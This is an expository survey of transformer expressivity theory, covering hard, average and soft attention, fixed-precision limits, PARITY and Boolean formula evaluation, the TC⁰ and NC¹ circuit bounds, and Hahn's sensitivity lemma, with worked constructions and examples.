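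Barceló and colleagues dropped the masks and allowed arbitrary positional encodings. Hard attention can then recognise every language definable in first-order logic with order and unary numerical predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about a position i and the length n. One of these languages consists of the strings of a's whose length is prime, although there the encoding does most of the work. To replace the masks, Barceló and colleagues use scores that single out particular positions. The following one, with positions numbered from 0, always selects the next position:

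$$s_{ij} = 10 \cdot (-1)^{i+j+1} + \cos\left(\frac{\pi\,(2^{-i} - 2^{-j})}{10}\right)$$

The first term is −10 if j is an even number of places from i and +10 otherwise, which rules out i itself because it is zero places away. Among the remaining positions, the cosine is largest where $2^{-j}$ is closest to $2^{-i}$, at j = i + 1. The construction is correct but needs extremely high precision. At i = 100, position 101 scores only about $10^{-62}$ higher than position 103, a difference that would be lost in any common number format.

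Barceló and colleagues left open whether hard attention can recognise languages outside this logic. It can, and the language of palindromes is an example. A fixed formula can sort the possible first halves of a string into only a bounded number of types, whatever the length, but recognising palindromes over two symbols requires distinguishing all $2^{n/2}$ first halves of a string of length $n$. If the encodings give every position its own vector, a head can match each position with its mirror image. Facts about single positions cannot express this matching.

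### How averaging makes counting possible

Average hard attention can compute MAJORITY as soft attention does, by comparing the fraction of 1s with ½. It can also recognize 1DYCK. If "(" counts as +1 and ")" as −1, a string is correct when no prefix has a negative average and the whole string has an average of zero. The circuit proof by Hao and colleagues does not extend to average hard attention, because an average over an arbitrary set of positions can take exponentially many values, too many to record in O(log n) bits.

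Barceló and colleagues proved that average hard attention can also compute PARITY, along with every other yes-or-no task on bits that depends only on how many 1s there are. One way to do this is to turn the count into a position. Put a start marker at position 0, so that averaging over all n + 1 positions gives k/(n + 1), where k is the number of 1s. The positional encoding of j contains j/(n + 1), its square, and a bit that records whether j is odd. In the next layer, the last position gives position j the score

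$$s_j = 2 \cdot \frac{k}{n+1} \cdot \frac{j}{n+1} - \left(\frac{j}{n+1}\right)^2$$

which is highest at j = k. On 1011, the scores at positions 0 to 4 are 0, 5, 8, 9 and 8, each divided by 25. The head therefore attends to position 3 and reads that 3 is odd. The top score leads by only $1/(n+1)^2$, about one in a million for 1,000 bits, but with hard attention any lead is enough.

Average hard attention can imitate unique hard attention if positional encodings are available to break ties. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) describes a case where matching positions score 1 and the others score 0. Adding j/(2n) to the score at each position j gives the rightmost match the highest score and keeps non-matching positions at or below ½. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) uses similar bonuses for soft attention. Average hard attention is still limited to TC⁰, a circuit class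 that adds majority gates to AC⁰, according to *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023).

### Soft attention with a fixed number of bits

Counting of this kind needs numbers whose precision grows with the input, but real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Li and Cotterell (2025) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that soft attention with fixed precision, strict future masking and no positional encodings recognises exactly the languages definable with "at some earlier position" as the only temporal operator. Jerad and colleagues point out that leftmost hard attention recognises the same class of languages. At fixed precision, therefore, soft, average hard and leftmost hard attention are equally powerful, and rightmost hard attention is stronger than all three.

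Rounding limits how many positions an attention head can attend to. The head's weights sum to one, and any weight smaller than the number format's smallest positive value is rounded to zero, so only a bounded number of weights can be nonzero. If a head spreads its attention evenly over too many positions, all of its weights round to zero, so it cannot average over a long input.

Such a model can still detect whether an a occurred earlier, but it needs two layers. Suppose that at most 1,000 weights can be nonzero and that 5,000 a's precede the current position. A head that attends to all of them returns zero, as if there were none. Li and Cotterell add a head in the second layer that attends only to the a's where the first head detected an earlier a. These are the 2nd through the 1,001st, few enough for their weights to be nonzero. An a occurred earlier if either head detects one.

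Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) cite this inclusion in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* as a reason to use unique hard attention when modeling language models on long inputs. Their version chooses the rightmost position when scores tie and allows arbitrary positional encodings.

No fixed number format therefore allows attention to compute PARITY at every length. The length at which rounding begins to matter depends on how the hardware adds. In standard 16-bit floating point, a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing at 2,048, because the next number in the format is 2,050. In 32-bit floating point, it stops at about 16.8 million. Using a wider format for long sums and rounding only the result can avoid some of this error. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) allows for such wider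 sums and finds that models with only attention layers still cannot compute PARITY in a single pass.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on twelve languages, with 15 runs per language. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages within the theoretical class, but no run did on any of the other seven.

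| Task | Within the class? | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol | Yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| Last symbol | No | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Brackets up to depth 1 | No | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Brackets up to depth 2 | No | 83.4% | 64.2% |
| PARITY | No | 52.1% | 50.6% |

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had at least one perfect run on every language. The results match the theory closely, but rounding cannot have caused the failures, because the models used 32-bit numbers and, as Li and Cotterell note, the strings were always short enough for a head to attend evenly to every earlier position. The pattern may therefore depend more on which solutions training finds than on which ones fixed precision allows.

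The failures on brackets also depend on the lack of positional encodings. The transformers in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* achieved near-perfect accuracy on bounded-depth bracket strings much longer than those in training when position i was encoded as i/n. With learned or sine-and-cosine encodings, they did not generalise well to longer strings.

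## Can transformers evaluate logical formulas?

Hahn chose PARITY partly because it is contained in a more natural task, evaluating logical formulas. Negation, written ¬, swaps 1 (true) and 0 (false), so two negations cancel. If x is 1, then ¬x is 0, ¬¬x is 1, and ¬¬¬x is 0. In general, k nested negations preserve the value of x if k is even and reverse it if k is odd.

Hahn concludes that transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas accurately if they cannot compute PARITY. This is right for hard attention, but a chain of negations alone doesn't prove it. A string such as ¬¬¬x has one more symbol than it has negations, so a model whose positional encodings distinguish odd from even positions can get the answer from the length of the string, much as it recognises (aa)\*.

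To force the model to count, we need formulas in which a given place may or may not hold a negation. English has them: "it is false that it is true that it is false that the door is open". In logic, the connective ∧ ("and") can do the job of "it is true that", because 1 ∧ y always equals y. Write each operator in front of whatever it applies to. Then ¬¬¬ reverses the value of the formula after it, and ∧¬0 leaves that value alone, since ¬0 is 1. Both take up three symbols. Now replace every 1 in a bit string with ¬¬¬ and every 0 with ∧¬0, and add a 0 at the end. The string 101 becomes

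$$\neg\neg\neg\;\;\wedge\neg 0\;\;\neg\neg\neg\;\;0$$

If we evaluate the formula from the right, its value starts at 0, becomes 1, stays 1 and returns to 0. The formula is true exactly when the original string has an odd number of 1s. The string 101 has two, so its formula is false.

If a hard-attention transformer could evaluate every formula, AC⁰ circuits could too, by the conversion of Hao and colleagues. Each symbol of a translated string depends on at most one of the original bits, so AC⁰ circuits could then also compute PARITY. PARITY is not in AC⁰, so no hard-attention transformer can evaluate every formula. The proof only needs the transformer to fail on formulas translated from bit strings. Evaluating those correctly would show little about whether a transformer can evaluate formulas in general, which matters for soft attention.

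### How hard is the full task?

A Boolean formula is 0, 1, or a combination (¬α), (α ∧ β) or (α ∨ β) of smaller formulas α and β, where ∨ means "or". Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is complete for the class NC¹. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) and many other papers on transformers rely on this result. NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits with depth proportional to log n can solve when each gate has at most two inputs. "Complete" means that formula evaluation is in NC¹ and that a much weaker computation can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it.

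Making a separate copy of each gate for every gate it feeds turns a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ into a tree. Each level has at most twice as many gates as the one above, so the lowest has at most $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$, which is still polynomial. A tree of gates is a formula, so plugging in the input bits and evaluating it solves the original problem.

It is less obvious that formula evaluation belongs to NC¹, because a formula may be nested almost as deeply as it is long. Working through 1,000 nested negations one at a time takes 1,000 steps. *A universal tree balancing theorem* (2017) breaks a formula into subformulas and "contexts", which are formulas with a gap, arranged so that the pieces are nested only logarithmically deep. A context can only keep the bit in its gap, reverse it, or replace it with 0 or 1. A circuit can therefore combine neighbouring contexts in pairs before the bits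 in their gaps are computed, and ten rounds of pairing are enough for 1,000 negations. Buss's result also depends on the formula being a string. If the input instead lists the operators with pointers between them, evaluation is complete for logarithmic space, a class that contains NC¹.

Contexts also show why negation isn't the main source of difficulty. If a formula forms a single chain, where every ∧ and ∨ has a plain 0 or 1 on one side, we can evaluate it by finding the outermost step that forces a fixed value and counting the negations outside it. In ¬(1 ∧ ¬(0 ∧ α)), the part 0 ∧ α is 0 whatever α is, and two negations surround it, so the whole formula is 0. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for formulas where ∧ and ∨ join two long formulas.

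Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as evaluating logical formulas, because formulas can be translated into arithmetic. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) does this by turning ¬x into 1 − x, x ∧ y into x × y, and x ∨ y into 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y). *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025) also starts from Boolean formulas to show that a prediction task in symbolic regression, the search for an equation that fits some data, is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

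### Circuits that can count

For attention that averages, the relevant class is TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with majority gates. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) defines it with threshold gates, which check whether at least k, or at most k, of their inputs are 1. A circuit with these gates can compute PARITY at depth three for any input length. For each odd k, one gate checks whether the string has at least k ones, another checks whether it has at most k, and an AND gate combines the two. An OR gate then outputs 1 if any AND gate does. For 1,000 bits, the circuit has 1,501 gates.

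Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved the TC⁰ limit on average hard attention for transformers that use floating-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal extended it to soft attention, provided that every number in the model has at most a constant times log n bits. With a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so a number might have 40 or 100 bits, which is enough to specify any position in the input but far too few to store the whole input.

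The proof uses brute force, as the one for hard attention does, except to compute the weighted average over all n positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that this step needs threshold gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one procedure with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for every input length. Without such a requirement, circuit families can solve even undecidable problems, because the circuit for each length can have answers built in. Their bound applies to exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs, and they stress that it leaves open what a transformer can do on short ones. The bound also covers only a single pass, without a scratchpad.

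### Why failure is hard to prove

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Whether the reverse holds is an open problem, but *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) notes that the two classes are commonly conjectured to differ. If they do, no TC⁰ circuits can evaluate all Boolean formulas, because this task is NC¹-complete and TC⁰ circuits for it would yield TC⁰ circuits for every problem in NC¹. Transformers with average hard attention, or with soft attention at logarithmic precision, would also be unable to evaluate all formulas.

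For one version of the model, proving that transformers cannot evaluate formulas without assuming the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is at least as hard as proving the conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma that logarithmic-precision transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ when the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with n. A proof that these wide transformers cannot evaluate formulas would therefore show that a problem in NC¹ lies outside TC⁰.

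This implication does not follow for transformers of fixed width. A proof that they fail might exploit a weakness that TC⁰ circuits don't share, just as Hahn's method rules out approximate majority for hard attention even though AC⁰ circuits can compute it. Unconditional proofs of failure exist for other tasks. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, describe a recent breakthrough showing that shallow decoder-only transformers, which use a causal mask, cannot compose functions unless their width grows polynomially. Even this looks difficult to prove without the mask. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the breakthrough paper also shows that lower bounds for unmasked transformers would imply lower bounds for constant-depth symmetric circuits, where the usual method of random restrictions does not work.

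PARITY cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because that requires a problem outside TC⁰ and the three-level circuit above puts PARITY inside. Average hard attention can also compute PARITY. So although the link between parity and logic answers the question for hard attention, it doesn't for models that can count. Such a model might track nested negations perfectly and still be unable to evaluate formulas in general.

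In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open even the question of whether TC⁰ equals PTIME, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. PTIME contains NC¹, so separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would have answered it. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), but found in it no technique for separating traditional classes. An OpenAI result from the same month implies that Boolean circuits testing a list for repeated entries must grow slightly faster than the input, as Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) explains. This doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹ either, since both allow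 circuits of any polynomial size.

### What more layers change

All of these limits assume a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) lets the number grow in proportion to log n by repeating a block of layers more often on longer inputs. With average hard attention, such models can recognise every regular language, meaning every language a finite automaton can recognise. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise some of these languages.

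The standard way to save depth is again to combine pieces in pairs. Any stretch of the input acts on the automaton as a function from the state before it to the state after it, and two neighbouring functions combine into one. If the layers need not be identical copies of one block, then

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough for strings of length n. By this formula, 32 layers handle any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers handle about 262,000. Extra width is a poor substitute. A fixed-depth model stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input.

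Merrill and Sabharwal leave Boolean formulas to future work. The TC⁰ bound no longer rules out evaluating them, because logarithmic-depth circuits with majority gates can solve every problem in NC¹, including formula evaluation. But a formula first has to be broken into balanced pieces, whereas an automaton's input is already laid out in a line. Evaluating Boolean circuits, where one gate's output can feed several others, is probably too hard even at logarithmic depth, because it would be possible only if every problem in PTIME could be solved in very few parallel steps, which most theorists doubt.

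### Experiments

In 2018, before the theoretical work, Tran and co-authors compared transformers with LSTMs on English subject–verb agreement and the evaluation of logical formulas. According to Hahn, their results suggested that LSTMs are better at learning hierarchical structure. Comparing trained models cannot show whether the weaker model was unable to represent a solution or training failed to find one. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proposed training transformers on problems that supposedly separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Perfect generalisation to harder instances than those in training would be more informative than failure, because it would hint that the problem belongs to TC⁰ after all.

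In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal ran experiments on a task of this kind, though not with formulas. The input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and at every position the model must output the combined effect so far. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. For each depth, they recorded the furthest position at which the best model had at least 95% accuracy.

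That position n and the number of layers d closely followed the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

On this line, 6 layers reach position 23 and 24 layers reach position 313. Each doubling of the length requires 4.8 additional layers, not far above the 4 in the theoretical construction. Width helped much less. With the depth held at 6 layers, the fitted curve rises only from position 9 to position 30 as the width grows eightfold, from 128 to 1,024.

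## How much can one symbol change the output of soft attention?

Fixing a few symbols cannot make a soft-attention head ignore the rest of the input, because the head leaves some weight on every position. Hahn therefore used a different approach for soft attention, and measured how far the output moves when one symbol changes. His Lemma 5 compares two inputs of length n that differ in one symbol, at any position i except the last, where the model produces its answer. If y and y′ are the final vectors at the last position, then

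$$\|y - y'\| \le \frac{K}{n}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The number K depends on the transformer, but not on n, on i or on the other symbols.

When a head averages all n bits equally, flipping one bit changes its output by exactly 1/n, so no general bound on the change can shrink faster than 1/n. The lemma gives the same rate for heads that concentrate on some positions and for any fixed number of layers.

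### The assumptions

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* lists the assumptions behind the lemma and several ways to avoid them:

| Assumption | Role in the proof | How a model can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax weights computed from unscaled scores | Each weight shrinks as the input grows | Multiply the scores by log n |
| Fixed parameters, layers and heads | K is the same at every length | Use more layers or larger parameters for longer inputs |
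| Bounded positional encodings | Scores stay between two limits, −A and A | Encode position i as the number i |
| Lipschitz-continuous position-wise steps | A difference of order 1/n stays of order 1/n | Use layer normalisation with ε = 0, or round |

A function is Lipschitz-continuous if there is a constant M such that moving its input by a distance t never moves its output by more than Mt. The feedforward step has this property because its weights limit how fast its output can change. Rounding to the nearest whole number lacks this property, since it sends 0.4999 to 0 and 0.5001 to 1.

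The limits on the scores follow from the other assumptions. A finite alphabet has finitely many symbol vectors, and the positional encodings add only a bounded amount. Each layer averages vectors and applies Lipschitz steps, so no vector exceeds some fixed length F. The scores are dot products of these vectors under fixed parameters, so they are bounded too. The lemma does not limit numerical precision.

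Hahn's model has no layer normalisation. Chiang and Cholak note that the lemma still applies to layer normalisation with ε > 0, which is Lipschitz-continuous. But the constant K can then be very large. With ε = 0.00001, one normalisation step can multiply a small difference by up to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316, so four steps, as in a two-layer transformer, could multiply it by up to 10 billion.

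### A cap on every weight

A position gets the largest possible weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

With A = 1, the cap on the right is 0.075 at n = 100 and 0.0007 at n = 10,000. The cap rises exponentially with A. With A = 5, it exceeds 1 until n reaches about 22,000, so it does not constrain the head on shorter inputs.

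Some strings come close to the cap. Suppose a 1 scores 3 and a 0 scores −3. On a string of 400 zeros, flipping one bit to 1 gives that bit about half of the attention. On a string with 200 ones and 200 zeros, each 1 has a weight of only about 0.005. Hahn and Rofin point out that most bit strings resemble the second, so a single bit usually has far less influence than the worst case allows.

### Changed values and changed weights

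When the symbol at position i changes, a first-layer head at another position j still has the same input vector and query, but its result can change in two ways. The value at position i may be different, which *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) calls the value pathway. The attention weights may also be different because position i has a new score, which the paper calls the attention-weight pathway.

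If the new value at position i differs from the old one by at most D, this difference changes the head's result by at most D times the weight of position i, which is at most $D e^{2A}/(n-1)$.

Hahn's printed proof contains only this term, because it uses the same attention weights for both inputs. But a change in the weights can change the result even if every value stays the same. Take n = 100, let every other position score 0, and suppose the flip raises the score of position i from −1 to 1. The weight of position i then rises from 0.0037 to 0.0267. If the value is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere for both inputs, the head's result rises by 0.023.

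The missing term is also of order 1/n. Let α and α′ be the old and new weights of position i. The other scores are unchanged, so the other weights keep their proportions to one another and now share 1 − α′ instead of 1 − α. The changes in all n weights therefore add up to 2|α − α′|. Since α and α′ both lie between 0 and the cap, this total is at most $2e^{2A}/(n-1)$. No value is longer than some fixed F (we can choose F large enough to cover the values as well as the vectors), so the changed weights move the result by at most F times that total. Together, the two effects give

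$$\|b_j - b'_j\| \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}\,(D + 2F)$$

where $b_j$ and $b'_j$ are the head's results for the two inputs. In the example, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 reduces the change from 0.023 to 0.00023.

The feedforward step can multiply the difference by at most a constant. So after one layer, every vector except the one at position i has changed by an amount of order 1/n. The vector at position i can change much more, because its skip connection carries the new symbol directly.

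### Through the remaining layers

The same argument works for each later layer, with one complication: all the vectors may now have changed slightly. Suppose the vector at position i has changed by at most P and every other vector by at most Q/n, where P and Q do not depend on n. A head in the next layer, at any position j other than i, then has three sources of change. Up to constant factors from the linear maps, they are:

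1. The value at position i may change by P, but its weight is at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. The other values change by at most Q/n each, and their weights sum to at most one, so together they contribute at most Q/n.
2. The score of position i may change by a constant amount. As before, this shifts a total weight of at most $2e^{2A}/(n-1)$.
3. The other scores may change as well, because the query at j and the other keys have moved, but only by some δ of order 1/n. This multiplies each weight by a factor between $e^{-2\delta}$ and $e^{2\delta}$, so the changes in the weights add up to at most $e^{2\delta} - 1$, or roughly 2δ.

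Each contribution is of order 1/n, and the feedforward step and skip connection preserve that order. The vector at position i changes by at most 2F, because both versions of it have length at most F. The next layer therefore starts with the same kinds of bounds but larger constants, and after L layers the vector at the last position has changed by order 1/n.

Hahn and Rofin's later proof accounts for changes in both the values and the weights. For layers above the first, they bound the change in a head's result at position j by a constant times the sum of the change in the vector at j and the average change over all n positions. If one vector changes by P and the others by Q/n each, that average is at most (P + Q)/n.

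The constants grow quickly with depth. For a transformer with two layers, one head per layer, A = 1 and a feedforward step with Lipschitz constant 1, Hahn's formula allows a final change of about 124,000/n times the original change in the symbol's vector, even without the missing term. For inputs shorter than about 124,000 symbols, the output could therefore change by more than the symbol's vector did without violating the bound. Like the theorem on hard attention, the lemma describes what happens for long enough inputs and gives no practical estimate of how long they must be.

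### The effect of a causal mask

Hahn's proof assumes that every position can attend to the whole input. Under the causal mask of a text-generating model, position j can attend to only j positions, so the cap on its weights is about $e^{2A}/j$. Near the start of the input, this cap doesn't constrain the weights, and a change to the first symbol can alter the next few vectors substantially. Kozachinskiy and colleagues observe that the mask makes no difference in a one-layer model, because only the last position matters and it can attend to the whole input. In a model with more layers, the later layers also receive the altered vectors.

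Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that the bound with a causal mask is

$$K\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

Their proof accounts for the changed weights and allows rotary positional encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The logarithm comes from adding up the changes at earlier positions. After the first layer, the change at position j is of order 1/j, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n. Each further layer adds up such changes again, contributing another factor of ln n.

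Qiao and colleagues also show that these factors can occur, using layers that add to each vector the plain average of all the vectors its position can attend to. Suppose there are two such layers and 1,000 positions, all holding the symbol 0. Changing the first symbol to 1 then changes the output by 0.0095 with a causal mask and by 0.003 without one.

The masked bound still tends to zero for any fixed number of layers, but n may have to be very large before the bound is small. With ten layers, $(\ln n)^9/n$ increases until n is about 8,100 and falls below 1 only when n reaches about 25 trillion.

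### Length and distance

In all these bounds, n is the length of the input. The proof doesn't use the distance between the changed symbol and the output position, so the lemma limits the symbol next to the output as tightly as the first symbol in the input. With A = 1, adding 9,900 irrelevant symbols to the front of a 100-symbol input lowers the cap on the weight of the symbol beside the output from 0.075 to 0.0007, though that symbol is no further away. A positional encoding that favours nearby symbols can raise that symbol's score to at most A, so the cap still holds.

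The lemma sets the same upper limit for every position, but actual influences can differ and need not decrease with distance. In the example with two masked layers and 1,000 positions, changing symbol 1 moves the output by 0.0095, while changing symbol 999 moves it by only 0.0020. The first symbol has more influence because every later position attends to it and passes some of it on. The lemma does not cover the last symbol, because the skip connections carry it straight to the output.

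Hahn contrasts this with recurrent networks, where one flipped bit can change the final state however long the string is. He also notes that a similar proof works for other fixed-depth architectures that combine an unlimited number of inputs smoothly, such as convolutional networks that average over positions. The limit therefore comes from smooth averaging in a fixed number of steps.

### The loss on parity and brackets

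Hahn's Theorem 6 turns the lemma into a statement about cross-entropy. For PARITY, a two-state automaton generates random strings. It can stop only when the number of 1s so far is even, and then it stops with probability p. Whenever it doesn't stop, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. The transformer reads the start of such a string and predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end of the string.

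Suppose p is 0.2 and the output position holds a marker, so that the lemma applies to every bit. After an even prefix, the correct probabilities that the string ends, continues with 0 or continues with 1 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. After an odd prefix they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Flipping the last bit turns an even prefix into an equally likely odd one, since the automaton emits 0 and 1 equally often. The model's final vectors for the two prefixes differ by at most K/n, so on long inputs it must make almost the same prediction for both. The best single prediction is the average of the two distributions, which is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Its cross-entropy is 1.37 bits per symbol, compared with 1.26 for a predictor that is given the parity. Hahn calls the higher figure chance level, because a model can reach it from the overall symbol frequencies.

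For 2DYCK, Hahn generates strings by a random process that opens a bracket with probability p, choosing round and square brackets equally often, and otherwise closes the last open one. Some prefixes end with a closing bracket but still have an open one. After ([], for example, the next closing bracket must be round. If the first symbol is changed to a square bracket, giving [[], it must be square. On long prefixes of this kind, the model's predictions for the two versions are nearly the same, so it can only guess which type of bracket to close. This guess has a loss of 1 bit, while a perfect predictor would have no loss on this choice.

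Hahn shows that such prefixes make up at least some fixed share $P_0$ of all long prefixes, and the next symbol after one of them is a closing bracket with probability $1-p$. The average loss therefore stays at least $P_0(1-p)$ bits above the optimum. If $P_0$ were 0.2 and $p$ were 0.4, the gap would be at least 0.12 bits. Other predictions can remain accurate, so the theorem does not imply that the whole loss is at chance level. For example, when the last symbol is an opening bracket, the model can tell from that symbol which type of bracket it must close.

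### Low confidence and perfect accuracy

None of this prevents a transformer from giving the right answer every time. For PARITY, the final number z, which the model converts into a probability, must be positive on one of two neighbouring strings and negative on the other. If the two values differ by at most K/n, both are within K/n of zero, but they can still have the correct signs.

With K = 100 and n = 10,000, the margin is at most 0.01. The probability of the right answer is then at most 0.5025, and the loss is at least 0.993 bits. Always choosing the more probable answer would give perfect accuracy, but sampling from the model's probabilities would give a wrong answer almost half the time. Qiao and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, which usually sample their output.

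They also prove a general version of this limit. Changing m symbols moves the output by at most m times the bound for one symbol. Some tasks have infinitely many inputs on which changing one symbol, or a number of symbols that grows more slowly than some power $n^a$ with a < 1, changes the correct answer. No fixed transformer of the kind they study can solve such a task while keeping its chosen token ahead of the alternatives by a fixed amount. Arithmetic is one of these tasks, because changing one digit in a long sum changes the total.

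A tiny margin can also be a problem inside the network. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* points out that a component whose "yes" and "no" outputs differ by only 1/n cannot supply another component that needs a fixed difference between them. Average hard attention avoids this problem. In the earlier construction that turns the number of 1s into a position, flipping one bit moves the head to a neighbouring position and switches its result between 0 and 1, whatever the input length.

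### How small influences add up

The lemma limits the effect of one symbol, but changing a fixed share of the symbols can still have a large effect. For a head that averages 10,000 bits, flipping one bit moves the result by 0.0001, while turning 2,000 0s into 1s moves it by 0.2. An average is therefore enough to compute MAJORITY on strings that are not too evenly balanced. If 60% of the bits are 1s, the average is 0.1 above the threshold of 0.5 at every length. Only strings near the threshold have margins as small as 1/n. On PARITY, flipping any bit changes the answer, so a correct model has a tiny margin on every string.

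FIRST depends on just one bit, so there are no other influences to add up. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer for it in which one head gives the first bit a score of c and every other position a score of 0. The other positions contribute nothing to the result, which is

$$z = \frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}\left(x_1 - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $x_1$ is the first bit and n includes a marker at the output position. The sign is always right. With c = 5, the probability of the correct answer is 0.574 at n = 100 but only 0.502 at n = 10,000. Any fixed c leads to the same decline, although letting the scores grow with log n prevents it.

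The lemma therefore cannot explain why PARITY is harder than FIRST. Hahn and Rofin define the sensitivity of a numerical output as one quarter of the sum of its squared changes over all n flips. If the two answers are −1 and +1, this agrees with the earlier definition and gives n for PARITY and 1 for FIRST. Under the lemma, each flip changes the output by at most K/n, so the sensitivity is at most

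$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot n \cdot \left(\frac{K}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{K^2}{4n}$$

This bound tends to zero as strings get longer, so it rules out full confidence on both FIRST and PARITY for long enough strings. Yet transformers do well at learning FIRST and other tasks that depend on only a few bits, and Hahn and Rofin conclude that such bounds underestimate what transformers can do.

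## Can soft attention compute parity all the same?

Soft attention can compute parity if its answers have to be correct but not confident. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer soft-attention transformer that puts every bit string, whatever its length, on the correct side of the decision threshold. This does not contradict Hahn's limit for soft attention, which concerns confidence rather than accuracy.

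Before 2022 there were hints that soft attention might be able to compute parity. RASP, a small programming language designed to mimic transformers, can express parity in a short program. Chiang and Cholak explain that this did not settle the question, because RASP differs from real transformers in two ways. Its attention spreads weight evenly over a chosen subset of positions, whereas softmax gives every position some weight. RASP also allows arbitrary operations on single positions, which a real transformer would have to perform with its feedforward network.

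### Turning the count into a position

Part of the idea comes from a 1986 feedforward network by Rumelhart and co-authors, which computes PARITY for strings of one fixed length. It has one hidden unit for each possible count of ones. Unit j outputs 1 if the string contains at least j ones, and the network adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered units. With three ones, units 1, 2 and 3 are on and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With two ones, it is 1 − 1 = 0. Longer strings need more units, so every length needs its own network.

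A transformer already has one vector per position and applies the same weights to all of them, so Chiang and Cholak used the positions in place of the hidden units. They could not copy the adding and subtracting directly, because attention averages rather than sums. If the number of positions is odd, the odd and even positions cannot receive equal total weight, and terms that should cancel leave a remainder. Their transformer instead marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s, then determines whether that position is odd or even.

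The input begins with a start token at position 0, and the model gives its answer there. In this section n counts the start token, so a three-bit string has n = 4 and positions 0 to 3. As before, k is the number of 1s.

Each position has a vector of nine numbers. Three of them are flags that record whether the symbol is a 0, a 1 or the start token. Two more form the positional encoding:

$$\frac{i}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(i\pi)$$

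The second is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The other four numbers start at zero, and the layers fill them in.

In the first layer, one head gives every position a score of zero, so each has a weight of 1/n. Averaging the flags for 1 gives k/n, and averaging the flags for the start token gives 1/n, since there is exactly one such token. Every position now holds the count as k/n, its own number as i/n, and the size of one step on that scale, 1/n.

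The feedforward network compares the two. At position i it computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)\Big)$$

If i is greater than k, all three terms are zero. If i is less than k, none of them is negative and they cancel. If i = k, the result is 1/n, which serves as the marker. If the string has no 1s, the marker is at the start token, which is why the numbering has to begin at 0.

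The second layer has two heads, and only their results at the start token matter. The odd head gives odd positions a score of c and even positions a score of −c, where c is any positive constant. The even head does the reverse. Each head averages the markers using its own weights, and the model subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's. The difference is positive if k is odd, because the marked position then has more weight in the odd head, and negative if k is even.

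When n is even, half the positions are odd, and the difference works out as

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh(c)}{n^2}, \qquad \tanh(c) = \frac{e^c - e^{-c}}{e^c + e^{-c}}$$

For positive c, tanh(c) lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of s, and with it the model's answer, depends only on k.

### The string 011

Take c = 1 and the string 011, so that n = 4 and k = 2.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
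| Symbol | start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i/n | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| cos(iπ) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| k/n, from the first head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marker | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
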